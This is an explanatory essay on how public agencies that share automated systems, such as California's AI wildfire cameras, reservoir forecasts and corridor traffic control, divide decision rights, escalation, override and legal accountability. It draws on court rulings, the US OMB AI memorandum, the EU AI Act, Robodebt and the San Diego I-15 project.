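# Decision rights, escalation and override when several public agencies share one automated system

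## What has to be settled when agencies share one automated system?

ALERTCalifornia is a network of more than 1,300 cameras on peaks, towers and rooftops across California. Software scans the images for smoke and alerts fire dispatchers when it finds a likely plume. The University of California San Diego runs the network, but the alerts go to the California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (CAL FIRE), the state's firefighting agency. ALERTCalifornia's *About* page lists federal, state and local agencies among those with access to the same cameras and software. This makes it a *shared system*, meaning one automated system whose outputs or actions serve two or more agencies with separate mandates.

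Public agencies share automated systems for flood forecasting, traffic control and water management. Each agency keeps its own legal duties, so besides building or buying the system, someone has to settle who decides on its outputs, when it must alert a person, how fast that person must answer, and who may overrule the system or switch it off.

### From a smoke alert to a fire engine

CAL FIRE, the university and DigitalPath, a company, developed the smoke detector in 2023 by training a model on data instead of writing rules for what smoke looks like. When it detects a possible plume, it sends an alert with a percentage of certainty and an estimated location, according to ALERTCalifornia's *Research & Technology* page. All 21 CAL FIRE command centres receive these alerts. So do intelligence centres such as the Interagency Operations Center in Riverside, according to KESQ's local news report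 *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires*. A person there looks at the red box on the image, checks other cameras and heat-detecting satellites, and judges whether there is a fire and where. Duty officers and command centre staff then send crews and equipment, as Heydenfeldt reported in *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* (2025).

On July 6, 2025, AI cameras sent an alert at 2:33 a.m. about a fire near Auburn, east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911. Staff at CAL FIRE's Grass Valley command centre verified the alert and sent engines, and crews put the fire out before it spread beyond 30 feet by 30 feet. Rogers describes the incident in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires* and adds that the cameras never dispatch engines or aircraft on their own.

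Published figures differ on how often the cameras detect a fire before the public does. CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion*, a page of achievements for 2019 to 2026, credits the cameras with alerts on 3,600 fires, more than half of them before any 911 report. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California* quotes Phillip SeLegue, CAL FIRE's chief of intelligence, as placing all 3,600 in 2025. But in KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026), SeLegue says the cameras detected 915 fires before the public did in 2025, about a quarter of 3,600. *California answers the call* (2026), from Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, counts over 900 such fires "on state lands", so my guess is that the smaller number may leave out fires on other land.

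The 2024 figures are firmer because two CAL FIRE officials separately reported that the cameras detected 1,668 fires, 636 of them before anyone called. Rogers compares these with the 7,553 wildfires in CAL FIRE's jurisdiction that year, which means that the cameras came first for about one fire in twelve. Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026) makes a larger claim, that the AI has been first to identify 51% of the state's fires since 2023. This fits CAL FIRE's numbers only if the 51% is a share of the fires that the cameras detected.

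### Four things to settle

*Responsibility* here means holding a *decision right*, the recognised authority to take, approve or veto a particular decision. Agencies need to know who holds each right before an alert arrives. Which agency is legally liable if a decision turns out badly is a related but separate matter. The allocation of decision rights is clear enough at Grass Valley, where the centre that verifies the alert also sends the engines.

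*Escalation* means passing a matter from the system to a person, or from one official to another with more authority. An *escalation threshold* is the stated condition, such as a probability or a water level, at which escalation must happen. A percentage of certainty can serve as a threshold only if people know what it means. A *calibrated probability* matches observed frequency, so events given 30% happen about 30% of the time. If a smoke detector assigns 80% certainty to each of a hundred plumes and forty of them are dust, a dispatcher who reads the figure as the chance of a fire will send too many engines.

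An *override* is a person's decision to replace or block one of the system's outputs or actions. A *suspension* takes the system, or one of its functions, out of use until someone authorises its return. A dispatcher who dismisses a smoke alert triggered by dust overrides that alert. Turning off smoke alerts for a whole county on a dusty afternoon would be a suspension, and every agency that relies on those alerts would lose them. There is therefore a good case for allowing many people to override but few to suspend, and for stating the conditions for each.

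A *response-time commitment* is an agency's promise to acknowledge or decide an escalated matter within a set time. The alert at 2:33 a.m. would have been of little use if nobody had been obliged to look at it before seven. Agencies also need a *default on silence*, which is what happens if the deciding agency does not answer in time. The matter might go to a more senior official, or the system might do nothing or go ahead.

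Agencies have to settle these questions together. A lower threshold produces more alerts, which makes it harder to keep a promise to answer within five minutes. Staff who fall behind will either miss alerts or start dismissing them in bulk.

### Operator, owner and deciding agency

The *system operator* runs and maintains the shared system, but need not be entitled to decide on its outputs. The *deciding agency* is the agency legally entitled to take a given decision, and one system can have several, each for a different decision. A third role is that of the owner of the physical asset, which is the dam, tower, road or land.

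In California, the university is the system operator and CAL FIRE is the deciding agency for its own crews. Large utilities such as Pacific Gas and Electric contribute camera sites and equipment. Infobae puts the annual budget at up to $14 million, mainly from CAL FIRE and the utilities, but paying for cameras gives a utility no authority over where engines go. Pointing a camera is a separate right, which ALERTCalifornia's *FAQs* reserve for emergency managers trained by the programme. These managers come from many agencies, and two of them could easily want to point the same camera at different ridges at the same time.

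One person can also hold more than one of these roles. *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026), an article on Microsoft's website, introduces Zachary Wells as both deputy chief of the Kern County Fire Department and deputy director of operations at ALERTCalifornia. This overlap probably helps the engineers understand what firefighters need, but it is also a reason to attach decision rights to offices rather than individuals, so that everyone knows which role an instruction comes from.

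An operator without decision rights still has a lot of influence. ALERTCalifornia is working with Microsoft on technology that might go beyond its existing detector. ALERTCalifornia's *New collaboration expands capabilities and enhances natural disaster resilience* reports the developers' claim that, in preliminary results, detection came up to 10 to 30 minutes earlier. If a new detector also raised more false alarms, the operator's choice of software would change the workload of every command centre.

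Wildfire agencies have long had to separate the owner's role from the responder's. A U.S. Forest Service agreement on reciprocal fire protection distinguishes the "jurisdictional party", which is responsible for managing the land, from the "protecting party", which manages the incident under its own jurisdiction or by contract. The jurisdictional party may never give up its legal responsibilities. CAL FIRE and the Forest Service renewed their statewide agreement in December 2025. The agreement's priority is to send the closest available resources regardless of jurisdiction, according to the California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE and U.S. Forest Service Renew Statewide Wildfire Agreement* (2025). A university's software can therefore raise the alarm for a fire on federal land, and a state engine can respond first, while the federal agency remains responsible for the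 land.

Agencies should decide deliberately who checks the system's alerts, because whoever does so holds a decision right. In California the command centres check them, while in Arizona someone else does so first. The Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026) describes a camera in the Coconino National Forest whose software flagged possible smoke one March afternoon. Human analysts ruled out cloud and dust before alerting the state's forestry agency and Arizona Public Service, the utility for which the camera had been installed. Firefighters contained the blaze before it passed 7 acres. Pano AI, which supplies cameras to the utility, has a person review every alert before sending it, its chief executive told KBIA. This review spares fire agencies many false alarms, but if an analyst wrongly dismisses a plume, the agency that would decide how to respond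 may never hear of it.

### Three kinds of overlap

The way agencies overlap when they share a system affects which of the four matters will give them trouble.

Some agencies have *different duties over one asset*. Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in Northern California, is divided at an elevation of 737.5 feet. As Malasavage explains in *Integration of FIRO and WCMs*, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers manages the space above that line to catch floods, and the local water agency, Sonoma Water, manages the supply stored below it. Flood managers used to have to release water that the region might later need. Under the revised operating manual, the Corps may keep up to 11,650 acre-feet of it in the flood space when the National Weather Service's five-day streamflow forecasts permit. The Corps' operators "retain full operational control and authority", according to Russian River Flood Control's *Coyote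 Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update*. A written manual, not a learned model, connects the forecast to the decision. Most of the work in a case like this is drawing the boundary, and once the agencies have drawn it, each can usually manage its own side.

Other agencies act at *successive steps of one response*. On August 17, 2026, a fire in Ventura County, just west of the Malibu city limits, prompted evacuation warnings for residents along two roads, according to The Malibu Times' *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection*. Delays in detection, firefighting and evacuation add up. If three offices each take a reasonable twenty minutes, residents get their warning after an hour. Response-time commitments matter most here, and the agencies have to work them out backwards from the time that people need to leave.

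The hardest overlap is between agencies with conflicting aims. Fisheries, wildlife and water-quality agencies advise on special releases from the same two reservoirs on the Russian River system, Lake Mendocino and Lake Sonoma. According to a presentation by Sonoma Water, one such release, at Lake Sonoma, can take up to 2,500 acre-feet regardless of the water supply. Water released in a dry year is not available later. Even with a more accurate forecast of how much water there will be, the agencies could still disagree about what to do with it. Such agencies need a rule on who must approve a release and who can block it.

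The same agencies can overlap in all of these ways at once, which is one reason a single general promise to cooperate settles little.

### How far the system goes by itself

Automated systems also differ in how much they do before a person steps in. Four degrees are enough for most purposes:

- **Inform.** The system supplies a forecast or an alert, and people work out what to do. ALERTCalifornia belongs here.
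- **Recommend.** The system proposes a particular decision, such as sending two engines from a named station, and nothing happens until the deciding agency approves it.
- **Act unless vetoed.** The system announces an action and carries it out unless an authorised person blocks it within a stated time.
- **Act.** The system carries out the action without waiting for anyone. People can still override or suspend it, but often only after the action has begun.

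Traffic control already reaches the last of these. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* (Santoro, 2026) cites Los Angeles and New York, where AI-enabled systems adjust traffic signals without approval for each change. Agencies can make this more acceptable by limiting the system to *pre-authorised actions*, which they have approved in advance for use under stated conditions.

Santoro, a professor of management, doubts that a human reviewer at the end of the process provides much accountability, because by then designers have already fixed the objectives and trade-offs, and the reviewer sees only the results. He wants governments to decide beforehand which thresholds trigger human review and where full automation is off limits. His main example is a hypothetical city, so he offers an argument rather than a measured effect. But a small version of the problem appears even in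 a system that only provides information. Rogers mentions that developers had to stop the smoke detector from reporting steam from the Geysers, a group of geothermal fields in Sonoma County. That was surely sensible, but it was also a decision about what dispatchers would no longer see, and no dispatcher reviewing alerts one by one could have reversed it.

### A river with three agencies

An invented example combines most of these difficulties. A town lies on a river, downstream of a dam. A forecasting office runs a single model that forecasts the chance of the river flooding the town, but the office has no say over the dam or the town. The dam authority owns the dam and can release water early to make room in the reservoir for the coming flood. An environmental regulator must consent to large releases, because a sudden surge can scour the riverbed and strand fish. The city emergency office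 warns residents.

The forecasting office is the system operator. The other three are deciding agencies, each responsible for its own decision, and the dam authority also owns the physical asset. The dam authority and the regulator have different duties over the same water, and their aims conflict whenever a large release would protect the town but harm the river. The city's warning comes a step later, because the release raises the river as it passes through the town.

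Suppose that on a Friday evening the model puts the chance of a flood at 30%. If the dam authority releases water and the storm misses, it has damaged the river and lost stored water for nothing. If it waits until morning for a better forecast, it may not have time to make enough room in the reservoir. The city office can't tell residents how high the water will come until it knows whether the release is going ahead. The model can't give a usable figure either unless somebody has told the forecasting office what the dam authority intends, so the forecast depends partly on the decision it is supposed to inform.

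At the lowest degree of automation, the model shows all three agencies the 30% and their officials start telephoning. If the model also makes recommendations, it might propose a release of a given size at ten o'clock, but the dam authority would still have to approve the proposal and obtain the regulator's consent. If the model can act unless vetoed, the gates open at ten unless someone objects, even if the regulator's duty officer is asleep. The regulator's decision right over large releases has then shrunk from approval to veto, and this could happen through a software setting that the regulator never discussed.

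The agencies could avoid this by making the default on silence "no release", but that would leave the town exposed whenever the regulator is slow. Or the regulator could use the spring to pre-authorise releases up to a certain size under stated conditions, so that only larger ones would need a telephone call at night. The degree of automation can also differ between agencies. The model could open the gates for a small release by itself but only inform the city emergency office, whose staff would write the warning.

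## Which agency answers in law for a decision the system shaped?

Suppose the gates in the river example open at ten because the model recommended it, and the surge strands thousands of fish. The dam authority blames the forecast, and the forecasting office answers that it only runs the model. A court would normally begin with the statutes that give each agency its powers, because sharing software doesn't move those powers from one agency to another. If the dam authority holds the legal power to release water, it made this release, even if its duty officer approved the recommendation in four seconds.

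An agency can hold a power but in practice let someone else use it. Courts dealt with this long before agencies shared forecasting models.

### When does advice become a decision?

One of the most thorough American rulings on this question is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), which concerned telephone switches. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of the established telephone companies' networks new competitors could rent, considering whether competitors would be "impaired" without them. Because conditions varied from place to place, the FCC made a provisional national finding and let state utility commissions depart from it locally. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down that arrangement.

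The court held that a federal agency may normally delegate a decision to its own subordinates, but may delegate one to an outside body, public or private, only if Congress has authorised it. A statute that doesn't mention such delegation does not authorise it. The judges worried that the public would lose track of who was accountable and that the outside body might pursue its own goals.

The FCC had kept some control on paper. If a state commission did nothing for nine months, the FCC would do the analysis itself, and anyone aggrieved by a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling. These powers didn't save the scheme, because nobody could be sure when or whether the FCC would respond. By the same reasoning, a clause giving the dam authority "final authority" over releases is worth little if nobody there looks at a release before the gates open.

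The D.C. Circuit did accept three kinds of outside help:

- **Conditions.** The superintendent of a national seashore could require drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town before giving them a federal one.
- **Facts.** A federal agency could hire a contractor to survey treatment centres, since the agency still decided which ones to certify.
- **Advice.** An agency may ask anyone for recommendations, provided that it makes the final decision itself and doesn't merely "rubber-stamp" what it receives.

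A shared system that only informs or recommends is fairly easy to classify as a source of facts or advice, but one that acts by itself is harder to classify. If the dam authority chose the flood probability at which the gates open, it can argue that it made the decision in advance, with the forecast as a condition. If the forecasting office chose that figure, or changed it in a software update, the argument is much weaker. But these cases were about people and institutions, and a court might treat an algorithm differently.

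Stephenson (2021), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, admires the ruling but finds it hard to apply, because it is difficult to tell when reliance on an outside body has become a rubber stamp. He was a clerk to Stephen Williams, the judge who wrote the opinion. For example, the same court had earlier let a federal board certify actuaries who passed a private society's exam, although the board neither designed the exam nor directly reviewed it.

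Stephenson also criticises the court for giving almost no weight to the FCC's main defence, which was that state commissions knew their local markets better. This criticism matters more for forecasting than his first, because a dam official who must decide for herself but can't redo the hydrology may decide worse than the forecaster would have. Stephenson thinks that risk may be worth accepting, because agencies would otherwise be tempted to hand their hard choices to someone else. He also suggests that the FCC might have stayed within the law by taking reports and recommendations from the state commissions and deciding each case explicitly, even if it accepted nearly all the recommendations. A dam authority could do much the same by recording a named official's decision on each recommended release.

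In 2025 the Supreme Court considered a closer relationship, between the FCC and the Universal Service Administrative Company, which helps it run a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. The Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and took only non-binding advice from the company, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*. The FCC also appoints the company's board, approves its budget and makes it follow FCC rules, as Hogan Lovells' *US Supreme Court upholds FCC’s Universal Service Fund framework* explains. The judges asked who really decided in both this constitutional case and the 2004 statutory one.

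Few agencies have that much control over the operator of a system they use. CAL FIRE, for example, doesn't appoint the leadership of the University of California San Diego. An agency that relies on an independent operator therefore has to show that it treats the system's outputs as advice, since it can't claim to control the operator. Both rulings concern federal agencies, so a state or city would have to look to its own law.

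### Germany's joint job centres

German law has a comparable limit that is stricter in one respect. Under the "Hartz IV" welfare reforms, counties and the Federal Employment Agency ran joint offices for unemployed people. Several counties complained, and on December 20, 2007 the constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2007), held the joint offices unconstitutional. Waldhoff, in *„Hartz IV“ vor dem Bundesverfassungsgericht*, describes the conflict as one between the counties' right to carry out tasks on their own responsibility and an unlawful "mixed administration". An authority with a public task should in general perform it with its own staff, resources and organisation, so that people can tell who is responsible.

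The German parliament had expressly created these offices by statute. That sort of authorisation would have been enough in the American telephone case, but in Germany the joint offices survived only because parliament amended the constitution in 2010 to permit them. A shared flood forecast should be a far easier case than a shared office whose staff decide benefit claims together. But agencies planning a joint control room, with one duty officer deciding for all of them, would be wise to check whether an ordinary statute is enough.

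### What the White House memorandum requires of each agency

Rules specific to AI add duties without changing who holds which power. For US federal agencies, the main document is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. It states that officials keep the authorities and responsibilities that other laws give them.

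The strictest requirements apply to *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Under the memorandum, AI counts as high-impact by default when it is a principal basis for what an agency does in safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control. An agency that disagrees must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer.

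Two kinds of shared system fall outside these rules. The definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so the operating manual at Lake Mendocino wouldn't count as AI even if someone turned it into a program. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, so it could apply when a federal dispatcher acts on a smoke alert but not when a CAL FIRE dispatcher acts on the same alert.

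For high-impact AI, an agency must do seven things:

1. test the system before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor performance and adverse effects;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
7. give users and the public a way to send feedback, where appropriate.

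An agency that uses a model run by another body can test it without access to the model or its code, by sending it queries and examining the outputs. Someone in the agency who had no part in the development must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Vought wants that official to be at the lowest appropriate level and encourages agencies to choose someone who answers for the results of the work. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must safely end that use.

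A chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, must renew each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary.

These rules apply to each agency separately. Suppose that the forecasting office, the dam authority and the city office in the river example were all federal. The forecasting office might decide that its model merely provides information, while the dam authority treats the same output as high-impact because it uses that output to decide when to open gates, and both could be right. Each agency would then do its own testing and have its own official accept its own risk. Nobody would have to accept the risk that arises between them, such as the city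 issuing a warning that assumes a release the dam authority has just cancelled. One agency's chief AI officer could also waive a test that another agency was relying on. The memorandum has no rule for any of this, although it directs agencies to share their models and code. A council of chief AI officers coordinates AI across government, but it has no stated power to settle disputes of this kind.

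The departments' own plans don't fill the gap. The Department of the Interior has bureaus that run dams and measure streamflow. McMaster's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* gives the department a governance board, a safety board for decisions about risk, and AI coordinators in each bureau. The plan supports sharing code and working with outside partners, but it has no procedure for a system whose outputs another agency acts on.

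Much also depends on what counts as a "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, interpreted the term for hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM thinks many uses that support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the stricter rules. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the test is whether an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis. If officials merely ratify the output, the use is high-impact. This test is close to the court's ban on rubber-stamping, but failing it brings more paperwork and safeguards, not an invalid decision. The guidance covers only hiring. A dam operator who borrowed the test would have to ask whether an official with twenty minutes at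 night can independently review a river model.

Agencies classify their own systems, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* notes substantial variation in which of the roughly 3,600 reported uses they call high-impact. The deadline for the minimum risk management practices was April 3, 2026, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results at 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Hardly any agency used a waiver. The departments of Transportation and Commerce had published no update. Commerce houses the National Weather Service, whose forecasts many other agencies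 use.

Some of the reclassifications may well have been correct, but a partner agency can still learn little from another agency's label about how carefully anyone tested the system.

### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is any person or body, including a public authority, that uses an AI system under its authority for non-personal purposes. The definition does not limit a system to one deployer. The forecasting office could be the provider, and also a deployer if it uses the model for its own public duties, while the dam authority is another deployer.

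Most of the relevant duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This probably covers a learned model that controls traffic signals for safety, but it doesn't obviously cover one that forecasts whether a river will flood a town, even though lives may depend on the forecast. Another entry covers AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. That entry might not cover a smoke detector that only alerts a dispatcher, but it would cover one that ranked fires for dispatch. The Act's definition of AI, like the American memorandum's, excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

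Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people need to be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires each deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the regulator.

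Each of the three deployers may have a competent person with authority to stop the system. The Act doesn't rank these people or settle whether one agency's suspension should stop the system for everyone or only end that agency's own use. The dam authority would have to tell the provider and the regulator about a risk, but Article 26 doesn't require it to tell the city office that uses the same forecasts. It's also unclear whether the city office is a deployer if it only receives the forecast by telephone, because it may be using the output without using the system "under its authority".

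Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, but it exempts the critical-infrastructure systems listed in Annex III. Agencies that share a traffic or water system therefore have one less occasion when they might have to write down who will oversee it.

These duties don't apply yet because lawmakers postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Agencies in Europe have until those dates to settle among themselves what the Act leaves open.

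### Personal data has its own rule

European law has a rule for organisations that decide things together, but only for personal data. Under Article 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), two or more bodies that jointly determine why and how to process personal data are *joint controllers*. They must agree openly on who does what, particularly who informs people and who answers their requests, unless legislation has already settled this. They must also make the essence of the arrangement available to the people concerned, who can exercise their rights against any of the controllers regardless of the arrangement.

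Article 26 is close to what a shared system needs. It makes agencies divide the work explicitly and stops them from sending members of the public back and forth between offices. It may apply to a traffic system that reads number plates or a smoke camera that records identifiable hikers. It does not cover most flood and water systems, because river levels and rainfall are not personal data. Even where it applies, it allocates only duties about data, so two agencies could comply fully in handling number plates and still not know which of them may close a road.

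### Robodebt and the gap between two departments

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when one department knows the law and another runs the system. It raised debts against people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare, using a rule-based calculation rather than a learned model. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income figure from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

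Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and earned nothing in the second half. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income and received benefits. The system would then show an overpayment, and she would have to find old payslips to disprove it.

The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy, while Human Services delivered the payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers at Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the legislation. Human Services still developed the proposal, and the version that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't disclose that it involved averaging or would require a change in the law. The Commission also found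 that the departments were not candid with the Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017. Averaging continued until late 2019.

The division of work was one of several causes. The Commission also severely criticised individual ministers and officials, and there was strong pressure to save money. But the division meant that the people who had the legal advice did not operate the system. Social Services could object and then leave the matter to Human Services, which ran the scheme and could treat the law as the policy department's responsibility. If the agency that decides a legal question cannot stop the system, its advice can go unused for years while the system runs.

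### Is overlap worth keeping?

One response is to merge the agencies or give each decision to exactly one of them. Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) explains why legislators may not want to. Two agencies with authority over the same subject may compete, and each has a reason to gather information and expose the other's mistakes, but overlap also leads to duplicated work and conflicting decisions. Gersen also considers underlap, in which no agency clearly has authority over something. Shared systems can easily produce it. If a river gauge starts giving false readings, the dam authority may assume that the forecasting office checks the gauge, while the forecasting office assumes that whoever owns it does.

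Gersen's case for overlap also gets weaker when both agencies rely on one system. Two agencies that each made their own flood estimate could catch each other's errors. If both use the same model, they'll share its errors, and their agreement will look like confirmation. To keep catching each other's errors, agencies need independent evidence, such as a second model or an official's inspection of the river.

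In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi observe that overlapping mandates are everywhere in American government and that Congress rarely removes them. They argue that better coordination is usually more realistic than merging agencies, and can keep the benefits of overlap while reducing its drawbacks. The four main tools they describe are duties to consult, agreements between agencies, joint policymaking, and coordination by the President. They also want agencies to adopt written coordination policies and track what coordination costs and achieves.

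The tools differ in how strongly they bind agencies. An agency can consult another and then ignore it. Agreements between agencies are flexible and common, but courts generally won't enforce them, and a new agency head may lose interest in them. Joint rules take longer to make but are harder for one agency to abandon. The President can press federal agencies to cooperate but can't direct a state fire service or a city emergency office in the same way.

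Freeman and Rossi were writing mainly about regulation, where agencies often have months to consult. The dam authority and the regulator have only one Friday night, so a duty to consult won't help them much unless they consulted in the spring about which releases the regulator would accept.

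## Who should decide what, and can agencies agree in advance?

Road agencies face the same problem as the dam authority whenever a truck overturns at rush hour. Drivers leave the blocked freeway for city streets, where another agency controls the traffic lights, and the agencies have no time to meet. In 2006 the U.S. Department of Transportation began a programme to test *integrated corridor management*, in which agencies run a freeway, the streets beside it and the local public transport as one network. Agencies in San Diego and Dallas put shared systems into service, and a group in Los Angeles planned another. All of them had to work out how much they could agree on in advance.

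### Three ways to divide the decisions

Suppose a crash closes two lanes of a freeway. The state transport department controls the freeway's message signs and ramp meters, the signals that limit how fast cars can join. The city controls the traffic lights on the parallel street, and a transit agency runs the buses. A sign directing drivers to the parallel street won't help much unless the city gives that street more green time.

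The agencies could let one lead agency decide everything. This is quick, and the public knows whom to blame. But the lead agency may not know that the city dug up the parallel street that morning, and the city may lack the legal power to hand over control of its traffic signals.

Each agency could instead decide for its own assets. This leaves legal powers unchanged and uses local knowledge, but one slow or unwilling agency can spoil the response.

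Alternatively, all the agencies could approve a set of responses beforehand, and the system or a coordinator would choose among them when a crash happens. This makes the response fast, but the agencies have to plan for many crashes that never happen, and they will still fail to foresee some of the real ones.

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau, is a classic defence of keeping several agencies involved. Landau argued that duplication, which reformers tended to treat as waste, can make government more reliable, just as engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts. If two control rooms independently watch a freeway and each misses one crash in ten, both will miss only one crash in a hundred.

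Adding agencies makes a timely response less likely when all of them must consent to it. If four agencies must each approve a plan, and each independently answers in time nine times out of ten, all four will do so only 66% of the time. Landau's argument therefore supports having several agencies watch the road, but not requiring live approval from all of them. If they approve plans beforehand, a slow answer delays the planning instead of the response.

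### The right to decide and control in practice

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior, who has formal authority, and a subordinate both look for a good project. With probability *E*, the superior learns enough to choose for herself. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough that she prefers it to doing nothing. If the subordinate has a proposal with probability *e*, he effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

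Suppose the superior is a duty officer and the subordinate is a traffic system. She can check the situation herself 20% of the time, and the system has a usable proposal 90% of the time. Although she signs every order, her own judgement prevails 20% of the time and the system's proposal prevails 72%.

Aghion and Tirole show that subordinates gain real authority when the superior is overloaded, when a decision is urgent, and when there are several superiors, each of whom may leave the checking to the others. A rush-hour crash on a shared corridor can easily meet all three conditions. Giving a subordinate more control also strengthens its incentive to investigate. For example, a city that expects a lead agency to overrule it has little reason to study its own side streets.

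Somebody chose the options that software offers and how to rank them, even though the software has no interests of its own. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, makes this point about the commercial language models that firms use for advice, and argues that a system that proposes the options can gain real authority even if managers still sign off.

A lead agency that must ask the city which streets are open will often do what the city suggests. If each agency decides for its own assets, control may shift to whoever drafts the recommendation they all receive. Approving plans in advance gives much of the control to the people who write them, but the other agencies then have weeks instead of minutes to check them.

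### San Diego approved the parts and the rules

The system on Interstate 15 (I-15) covered about 20 miles of freeway between San Diego and Escondido, a stretch that carried 170,000 to 290,000 vehicles on a weekday. The San Diego Association of Governments (SANDAG), a regional planning body, led the project. Its partners included the state transport department (Caltrans), two transit agencies, three cities and the highway patrol (*Integrated Corridor Management Initiative*, Lee and Pack, 2012).

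At the centre was a *decision support system*, software that recommends what to do. It worked within *business rules*, which Robinson, Motamed and colleagues (2017), in *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management*, define as permissions, constraints and criteria that the agencies have agreed on beforehand. Their guide, written for the Federal Highway Administration, draws on a 2014 study by Spiller and colleagues to explain how the system worked:

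1. It combined data from road detectors, traffic signals, ramp meters and buses, and compared them with set thresholds. One threshold was a freeway speed 10 mph below free flow, the speed of uncongested traffic.
2. When traffic crossed a threshold, the system generated several response plans.
3. It forecast speeds and congestion under these plans 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead.
4. It scored each plan by the delay to travellers, compared with doing nothing.
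5. It recommended the plan with the best score and notified the affected agencies. Depending on the setting, it then carried out the plan automatically or waited for approval.
6. It kept forecasting, generated new plans if the congestion persisted or grew, and returned signals and signs to normal as the queue shrank.

The scoring counted people rather than vehicles, so delaying a bus with 40 passengers was far worse than delaying a car with one driver. Scoring the corridor as a whole can also favour a plan that some partners dislike. Suppose travellers would face 900 hours of delay in total if nothing were done, 700 under plan A and 650 under plan B. Plan B scores best even if it adds 60 hours of delay on one city's streets, because travellers elsewhere save more. A city engineer who answers to the people on those streets might reasonably prefer plan A.

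Local limits gave cities some protection against this. In San Diego, for example, the system could not divert traffic onto certain streets during school-zone hours, to protect children. Unlike a penalty in the score, such a rule excludes plan B if it sends cars past a school at eight in the morning, however much time the plan would save. In effect, the city has vetoed such plans in advance, so nobody has to contact it for a decision during the crash.

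Other jurisdictions have similar limits. Some keep trucks off particular roads, and some won't post specific detours on signs because they fear liability. A system without these rules would keep recommending plans that an agency had to refuse.

Accounts of San Diego differ on whether the agencies approved plans in advance. Robinson and colleagues report that the system had no predefined plans, but the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego* (2021) describes it as recommending pre-approved strategies. The Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* (2019) suggests how both could be true: the system picked from signal timings, ramp-meter programmes and sign messages that the agencies had already agreed on, and combined them into plans. By one estimate, well over a million combinations were possible,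 although the system considered far fewer.

The agencies had therefore approved the individual changes and the rules for combining them, but not every combination. This approach handles unusual crashes better than a fixed list of plans. It also makes it harder for an agency to know what it has agreed to, because two changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. For example, a longer green light on one street and a faster ramp meter nearby could together fill a junction.

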